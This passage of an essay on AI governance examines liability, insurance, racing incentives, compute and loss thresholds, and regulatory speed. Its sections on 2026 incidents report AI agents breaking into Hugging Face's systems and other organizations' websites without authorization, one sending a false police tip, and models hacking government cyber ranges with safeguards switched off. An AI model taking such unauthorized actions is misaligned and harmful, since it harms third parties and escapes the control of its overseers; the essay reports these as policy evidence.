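In the earlier release example, a model had a 5% chance of being unsafe and causing a loss of 300. A year of testing reduced the gain from releasing a safe model from 10 to 7. Suppose the developer collects the whole gain, but its assets are worth only 20.

In that case, releasing the model now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 to the developer, and waiting is worth 0.95 × 7 = 6.65. The developer therefore releases it now, even though this costs society 5.5 on average.

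If *L* is the most the developer can lose, it will wait only when

9.5 − 0.05*L* < 6.65

which gives the same threshold of 57 as before. This is more encouraging than it looks. A developer worth 60 could pay only a fifth of the damage, so most victims would get little, but it would still make the right decision.

The required amount rises quickly as the disaster becomes less likely.

| Chance the model is unsafe | Value of releasing now to a developer that can lose 20 | Value of waiting | Developer waits only if it can lose more than |
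|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5 | 6.65 | 57 |
| 2% | 9.4 | 6.86 | 147 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 6.93 | 297 |

Society does better if the developer waits in all three cases, though only slightly better in the last. When the chance of harm is 1%, liability makes a developer wait only if it can pay for almost the whole loss. Liability therefore works worst for harms that are rare and enormous, which is how most people describe the worst risks from AI.

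Reputation doesn't raise the limit on what a company can lose, because it is already part of the 20 that the company is worth. If all its customers leave, the company loses that value, but it can lose it only once. Its executives can lose more than the company can, because they can go to prison. Shavell listed criminal liability as one answer to this problem, along with safety regulation, a minimum level of assets, compulsory insurance and liability for other parties that control the injurer.

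### Raising the price of carelessness

Most accident law uses negligence, under which an injurer pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. Under strict liability, the injurer pays however careful it was, but courts apply this rule mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

When a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause, negligence rewards care more than strict liability does. Under negligence, proper care frees the company from liability completely, while under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. But a court has to know what proper care is, and experts still disagree about that for frontier models. Negligence also doesn't discourage a company from doing more of a risky activity. A developer that followed every accepted precaution would owe nothing for any harm that still occurred, so liability would give it no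 reason to train one model instead of ten.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed tougher liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous and apply strict liability. They would also award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when the harm was small but could have been catastrophic. Developers would have to carry insurance.

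Punitive damages in small cases could make a developer pay for a disaster that it could never pay for all at once. Suppose one kind of unsafe model causes ten small accidents, each doing damage of 2, for every disaster that does damage of 300. If courts added 30 to the damages in each small case, the developer would pay an extra 300 over ten cases, which equals the cost of the disaster. This would give it a reason to be careful before the disaster happens.

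This approach depends on small accidents happening first, and on a court being able to estimate how much worse each might have been. American judges might also refuse to award such large damages. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's loss will rarely be constitutional, and damages of 30 for a loss of 2 would be fifteen times the loss.

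Courts can also raise damages to make up for the times injurers escape liability. If victims hold a developer liable only a quarter of the time, a court can multiply the damages by four. Shavell's rule is to multiply damages by 1/*q*, where *q* is the chance that an injurer has to pay.

The multiplier works only if the developer is rich enough to pay the higher damages. Suppose the developer in the release example is worth 300, enough to pay for the whole loss, but has only a 15% chance of being held liable. Its expected payment after a disaster is 45, which is below 57, so it releases the model. The multiplier would raise damages to 2,000, but the developer still can't pay more than 300, so its expected payment is still 45 and it still releases the model.

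### What insurance can do

Many American states require drivers to carry liability insurance, partly because many drivers couldn't pay for a serious crash. A similar rule for AI developers would make them pay for a disaster in advance, through their premiums. Whether it would make them careful depends on how well insurers can judge the risks each developer takes.

Suppose the developer has to insure against the full loss of 300. An insurer that can check whether the developer has tested the model would charge at least 15 (5% of 300) for an immediate release and almost nothing for a release after a successful test. At a premium of 15, releasing now would be worth 9.5 − 15 = −5.5 to the developer, the same as its value to society. Waiting would be worth 6.65, so the developer would wait.

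Now suppose the insurer can't tell whether the developer has tested the model and charges 15 either way. The developer would lose money even if it ran the test, so it gives up on a model that would have been worth testing. If the model were valuable enough to cover the premium, the developer would buy the insurance and skip the test, because testing would reduce its income without reducing its premium. Shavell showed that when insurers can't observe how careful a company is, compulsory insurance can make it less careful than it would have been with only its own assets at stake.

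An insurer of frontier models would therefore need good tests and access to the developer's records, much as a regulator would. It would also have to be willing to insure them.

Insurers have been reluctant to cover AI risks. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. Even if that figure is right, it is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that bills in Congress use as the threshold for a catastrophic risk. A month later, the newspaper reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to use standard exclusions for generative AI written by Verisk, whose wording is common in American policies. A few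 specialist insurers do sell AI cover, mostly to businesses worried that a tool they use will make mistakes.

Insurers dislike losses that happen at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never get more than 150. If they all rely on one model and the same flaw would harm them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is $100 million a year in both cases, but a $10 billion loss could bankrupt the insurer, so insurance shifts the problem of being unable to pay from the developer to its insurer.

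Nuclear power raised the same difficulty in the 1950s. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required reactor operators to buy private insurance, had the government cover a further layer of damage beyond that insurance, and capped total liability. The act got reactors built but left the public carrying much of the risk. If Congress required AI developers to insure against catastrophes, it would probably face pressure to pass a similar law.

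### Who paid for the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. This was the escape that led to the kill switch bill. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that about 700 agents took part and reached some of the systems that run Hugging Face's service.

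Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, filed that suit, not Hugging Face. It did so in San Francisco on September 29. LASST says that it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident, and that OpenAI broke California's laws on unfair competition and computer access (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The complaint calls it unfair for OpenAI to keep "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", which is also the economist's objection. LASST also alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running without proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

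The suit asks for an injunction barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission or causing its agents to do so. The injunction would work more like regulation than liability, because a judge would restrict the company's future conduct. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes the order would push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

California has made such cases a little easier. A law that Governor Newsom signed in 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. A plaintiff still has to prove everything else, including that the defendant's conduct caused the harm. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went further than LASST and asked a court on September 28 to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology.

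By September, Anthropic had also reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization, according to Mascellino. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on October 9, described actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

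Anthropic said these actions had minimal impact. If so, a lawsuit for damages would be worth little to anyone, and ordinary liability would barely punish a failure that might have been much more serious on another website. Weil wants punitive damages for such cases.

The most significant legal response has come from a public authority, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as part of an investigation that began that summer (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models (Axios, 2026, *The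 FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The companies deserve some credit for disclosing many of these incidents themselves. Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which must have made some of the evaluations less useful. But a company that publishes a frank account of its failures gives evidence to people who want to sue or investigate it. A legal system that relies more on liability therefore gives companies more reason to investigate and disclose less.

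The effect on OpenAI's reputation is hard to see in its finances. Two months after the Hugging Face incident, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Basu notes that on the day LASST sued, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before their models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI was holding an event that day to launch new products, including a personal assistant. But chief executive Sam Altman said that the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Altman may well have meant it, and the delay deprived OpenAI of another way to raise money.

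### Careful people in a race

A developer's leaders might care about safety far more than the law requires and still cut corners, because they fear that somebody worse will win the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

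The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the cut brings a gain of ε*se*/μ. It also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but that matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*. The cost of the cut is therefore ε/*n*. Teams settle where the gain equals the cost:

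*s* = μ/(*en*)

If μ is at least as large as *en*, they choose complete safety.

Adding teams lowers *s* because each team is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, while the advantage of cutting corners stays the same. Similarly, Hardin's herder bears a smaller share of the damage as the number of herders grows.

With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the formulas for the chance of a disaster give these results.

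| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

In the model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has less room for precautions. This counts against the expectation that openness between developers makes them safer, although the model covers only openness about capability, not shared safety research.

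Adding teams can occasionally lower the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than precautions (μ = 10), the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams skimp on precautions in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Reducing enmity lowers the risk more reliably. When nobody knows anyone's capability, halving *e* to 0.5 in the first row of the table removes the risk for two teams and cuts it to 60% for five.

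These percentages aren't forecasts, because real developers don't run a single race with one prize, and they can add precautions as they learn. The model also leaves out courts and regulators. If a team that caused a disaster had to pay a fine equal to the value of a success, the chance of a disaster in the model would fall from 80% to 30%, assuming five teams, no knowledge of capability and the same values of μ and *e*. So liability could greatly reduce the risk even in a race, provided that someone was left to collect the fine and the company could pay it.

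### Six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

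Anthropic's delay is the best evidence so far that an owner will give up something valuable without a legal order. It is stronger evidence than Meta's delay of its Muse agent because Anthropic put off training as well as sales, and training is the work a developer in a race would least want to delay.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its competitors have not made a matching promise to stop training.

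The estimate depends on the group's model of AI progress, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. It also measures only one purpose of the delay. Six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of the next model, which would be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date. A company acting alone can do much more to make its own models safe than to slow the race.

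### Keeping promises to the White House

Companies can try to escape the race by all making the same promises. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and nine others joined later. They promised, for example, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased weights from theft and report what their models can and can't do.

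Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well all 16 companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. For each question, they looked for evidence published by the company itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

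| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

Apple had joined a year after the first group, so it had less time to publish anything.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private safety information with the government. By contrast, every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Such reports also advertise the models, so companies have a reason to publish them even without a promise to the president.

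The researchers gave a zero when they found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a sensible company won't explain in detail how it guards its weights. Several of the 16 companies also barely develop their own models, so the promise about weights hardly applied to them. Some high scores are also misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-made images and sound, many of them because they made no models that generate either.

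The low average therefore suggests that outsiders couldn't tell whether companies had kept their promises, because the White House had set up no way to check. It is only weak evidence that companies broke them. Wang and colleagues also couldn't show how much of the good behavior resulted from the commitments, since some companies would have tested their models anyway.

The White House accord of September 2026 deals with part of this problem. Each company is supposed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and to stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator each check that these controls work. A committee of the board receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. The 2023 commitments had no check on a company's own controls as thorough as this.

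But the accord is still voluntary, and Trump said AI companies should police themselves. The FTC might be able to treat a broken public promise as deception, as it has done with privacy policies. But the accord's terms are so general that the FTC would struggle to prove a company had breached them.

The terms are slowly becoming more specific. The White House said on December 3 that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). On that schedule, the companies will choose their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors are supposed to check.

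## Can governments know enough, act in time and reach every developer?

A government that doesn't want to rely on promises like the White House accord has to write its own rules, and critics of state governance doubt that it can write good ones. They argue that officials know too little about frontier models, that laws take years while models change in months, and that the developers who most need to be stopped may be in another country.

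### Knowledge that no official has

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that a central board can't plan a whole economy because nobody ever has all the facts about people's wants and the available resources in one place. Economists who thought a board could do this treated planning as a matter of calculating the best use of each resource from those facts. But a shipper, for example, knows which steamer is about to leave half empty. Official statistics don't include that fact, and by the time they could, it would no longer be useful.

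Prices let people act on facts they have never heard of. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because a source of supply has disappeared or somebody has found a new use for it. The price rises, and thousands of users economize without knowing why tin is scarcer. A planner would have to learn about the shortage, work out who could most easily manage with less tin, and order them to use less.

This is a strong argument against an agency that decides what people may use AI for. A hospital knows better than any ministry whether it would gain more from a model that reads scans or one that schedules operations. The argument is almost as strong against officials who tell developers how to train a model.

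Hayek's argument about knowledge is much weaker against safety rules. The price of tin carries information because somebody has to pay it, whereas the price of renting a model leaves out most harm to outsiders. Hayek accepted that such cases need rules. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he wrote that a government can ban poisonous substances or limit working hours without undermining competition, and that factory smoke harms people beyond the owner's property. Such rules apply equally to every firm and let each choose how to comply. A rule that no model may give substantial help to somebody making a pathogen could work the same way, provided that someone can test whether a model gives such help.

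Hayek was also writing about knowledge that somebody already has, but often nobody yet knows what a new frontier model can do. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks that hacking skill increasingly appears as a by-product of general improvements. A developer can therefore own a model for weeks before finding out that it is dangerous. Finding out requires tests, which people other than the owner can run.

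### What the British government learned by testing

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, a government research body founded in 2023, describes two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. Some of AISI's tests use a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step range called The Last Ones. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

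The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network with a route in that its builders had planted. AISI then spent five months with the security firm SpecterOps on a harder network, Zero Energy, which follows many of real companies' defensive practices and has no planted route in. Constantin (2026) reports how three OpenAI models did against Zero Energy in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

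| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No staff were defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that should stop an ordinary customer from using the models like this. But AISI wanted to find out what the models are capable of, and four days of testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch were enough to do so. This is evidence against the claim that governments can't understand frontier models. AISI's results also supported OpenAI's decision to rate the model's hacking ability "Critical",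 the company's highest rating, so the public no longer has to rely on OpenAI's assessment alone.

Zero Energy can't rank models that all get full marks, so AISI needs another range. If the new one also takes five months, several more models may be released before it's ready.

The other weakness is that AISI depends on developers for access. Only OpenAI could supply an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and AISI has no legal power to demand one, so a company that feared an embarrassing result could decline. All three models in this test came from OpenAI, and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says only that AISI expects to test other developers' models in the future. Hayek's argument doesn't explain this gap in the government's knowledge, since a legislature could close it by making access compulsory, as the SAFE AI Act would in the United States.

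### Counting operations

No agency can test every model this thoroughly, so it needs a cheap way to choose which ones to examine. European and American legislators chose the amount of compute used in training, measured in arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate this before training starts:

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters, or weights, and *D* is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models *N* counts only the active ones.

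A model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶. A model trained with 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations is almost ten times over the EU threshold but 4% short of California's, so it would have the heaviest duties in Europe and no special status in California.

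The formula covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. If that adds 5% more compute, the total becomes 1.008 × 10²⁶ and the model also crosses the threshold in California's SB 53. That law counts work done after pretraining, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU also counts it, in an Act that refers to cumulative compute and has a preamble mentioning fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. New York's RAISE Act largely follows California, though the version its legislature passed in 2025 also covered some models distilled from a frontier model. China's rules have no compute threshold.

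The rules are looser for a company that modifies another developer's model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, that company normally takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the model above, that threshold is 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Retraining an open model to stop it refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that.

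In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argued for these thresholds on the grounds that more compute generally meant a more capable model, developers knew the figure in advance, and outsiders could check it. A company that cut its compute to stay under the threshold would also usually end up with a worse model. They wanted compute used only as a first filter, to identify models that deserved a closer look. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, replied the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and capability was already weakening. Better data, distillation and extra computation when answering were letting small models beat much larger ones. Hooker preferred thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes and combined with other signs of risk.

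DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, soon supplied evidence for Hooker's argument. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that anyone could download and that roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests of mathematics and programming.

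### Frontier models below the frontier line

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used "considerably less". Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have taken more than 10²⁶ operations, since the claim covers only "most" models.

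If Nesov is right, California's law still covers Anthropic as a company, because training one model with more than 10²⁶ operations is enough. But the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model wouldn't apply to a record-breaking model below that threshold. The disclosure matters less for the European threshold of 10²⁵, since a model well under 10²⁶ can still be several times over it.

Updating a compute threshold is hard because a single number can't both track a given skill and cover only the leading few developers. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, a skill that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026. A law meant to cover models with that skill then has to lower its threshold ninefold in two years. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper and more companies train large models, so a law meant to cover only the leading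 few developers has to raise its threshold.

Legislators can at least make a compute threshold easy to change. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without a new Act and can designate a model that falls below it. California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them. The failure of a fixed threshold is a reason to distrust laws that rely entirely on one, but a much weaker reason to distrust a regulator that uses compute the way Heim and Koessler suggested.

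The legal paper *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that frontier AI laws assume capability comes from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to models that spend longer reasoning about each answer. It also reported growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", which now looks wrong given OpenAI's own figures.

### A limit on how well a model predicts

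OpenAI published those figures on November 22, 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each step, a model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a better model would have a lower loss.

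Pachocki expects further major capabilities to appear once loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but says, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He wants developers to agree on a loss limit and not cross it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A regulator could adopt the same idea. Limiting loss has a clear advantage over counting operations, because the loss stays the same if a developer finds a way to get the same model from a tenth of the compute.

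Pretraining loss also appears to have begun falling much faster, which looks important. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, analyzes the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Radar Digital gives METR's range as four to ten times, and notes that capability test scores haven't accelerated to match. The code sample is small, so part of the change could come from the measurement.

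Anthropic's main objection is that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a wider gap at OpenAI, where GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had similar losses but scored 127 and 149.

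The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A regulator who set a limit slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have stopped the unusually large GPT-4.5 but allowed the whole shift to reasoning models, the most important advance of the period.

A limit could also change what developers do. Kaplan expects it to push them toward more reinforcement learning, which carries its own safety risks. Lorica mentions another of Anthropic's worries, that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train, then make a larger jump once the limit rose.

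Comparing companies is difficult too, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. One company splits the passage into 100 tokens and reports 0.90 per token. The other splits it into 130 and reports 0.69, which puts it inside Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, expects this difference to make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than OpenAI's. Dividing the loss by characters instead would fix this, but the companies would still need to use the same test text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

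Anthropic prefers to combine several measures. It would test what finished models can do and whether they can evade monitoring, and would let independent evaluators see its internal processes. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These measures are closer than loss to what people worry about, but they are much harder to write into a statute, and a regulator can't verify any of them from outside. Counting operations has faults too, but chips and electricity bills provide outside evidence of how many were run.

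### Five years from proposal to penalty

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, five years and four months later.

| Date | The AI Act | What OpenAI was doing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission's proposal has no rules for general-purpose models | GPT-3 is ten months old |
| December 2022 | National governments add such models to their version | ChatGPT is a week old |
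| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the main terms | GPT-4 is nine months old |
| August 2024 | The Act comes into force | It releases its first reasoning model the next month |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | It releases GPT-5 five days later |
| August 2026 | The Commission can fine their developers | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before |

Negotiators had to add rules for the most capable models halfway through their work on the EU's AI Act, because the original proposal sorted AI by its intended use and a chatbot has no single use. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that Epoch's index of model capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024, a month after the European Parliament voted for the Act.

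The details were late as well. The code of practice for general-purpose models was due in May 2025 but came out on July 10, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. European standards bodies missed their deadlines for the technical standards on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. In 2026 the EU agreed to a delay. The delay mostly did not affect the rules for frontier models, so it is better evidence that Europe tried to regulate too much at once than that it can't regulate the most dangerous AI.

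Still, in the cyber tests, the best models went from sometimes beating a weak network in April 2026 to always beating a hardened one in November. A rule about the specific skills of the April models would have been out of date before a legislature could debate it.

Supporters of regulation reply that a law can set lasting duties and leave the details to bodies that work faster. A duty to test models for catastrophic risks can stay in force while the tests change. The European code took about ten months to write, much less time than the Act, and the Commission's office can revise its guidance without going back to Parliament. Aviation regulation works the same way. After an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration took three days to ground the aircraft, using a power it had held for decades. The Commerce Department also acted quickly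 when it suspended access to two Anthropic models in 2026, because export law already gave it the power.

The aviation case is only partly reassuring. The agency had left much of the work of certifying the plane to Boeing's own employees, and it grounded the plane only after a second crash, when other countries had already done so. A standing power lets officials respond within days to a danger they can see, but noticing the danger in time depends on testing, which requires access. Broad powers that officials can use within days are also easier to misuse than a statute that takes five years.

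### Developers in other countries

The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever they are based, but it is harder to enforce against companies abroad. Data protection regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million in 2022 for collecting photographs of residents. The Dutch regulator added a €30.5 million fine in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. A government can threaten a foreign company's assets or sales within its territory, but Clearview had neither in the EU.

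Even a government's power to shut a company out of its market is weaker when the company has published its model's weights. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company said it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights of its R1 model from Hugging Face and run it themselves.

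This gives a regulator limited time to act. In 2025 the open-weight models that AISI tested were six to ten months behind the frontier in hacking skill, and by early 2026 the gap had narrowed. AISI cautions that open models may not match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do so in ten months, a model that can hack as well as Mythos Preview would be free to download by about February 2027. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act now, most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

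Opponents of regulation go further and say that rules would hand the lead to China. How much a rule would shrink the American lead depends on what it delays. Suppose an American developer is eight months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, and a regulator needs two months to test each new model. If the developer can work on the next model during testing, each model comes out two months later than it otherwise would, and the developer's lead in released models falls to six months and stays there. If it has to wait for approval before starting the next model, it loses two months with each one, and the lead is gone after four.

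A rule that covers only release is close to the first case. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use could be closer to the second, because companies increasingly use each model to help build the next. That is a real drawback of testing early enough to catch escapes like the one in July. The China argument also depends on Chinese developers facing no delays of their own, but regulators there already approve chatbots before the public can use them.

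### What privacy law did to apps

Europe has already regulated technology across borders on a large scale through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The law requires a legal basis for using personal data and applies to foreign companies that serve people in the EU. Economists have since measured some of its costs.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps left the store and the number of new ones fell by half. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will become popular, so a fall in new apps also removes some that would have been hits. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to launch them, the researchers estimated that the law cut the benefit to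 users by about a third in the long run.

That figure leaves out any benefit from better privacy, and people may have been better off without some of the missing apps. Developers everywhere could have European users, so there was no clearly unaffected group of apps for comparison, and the result relies heavily on timing.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) used American startups as a comparison group. Relative to these, the number of weekly deals for European startups fell by 17.6%, and the amount raised in the average deal fell by 39.6%. These effects were measured over a few months, and some investors may only have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

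Large companies may have gained. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside firms that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these firms for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small firms than Google or Facebook, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Both effects had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising.

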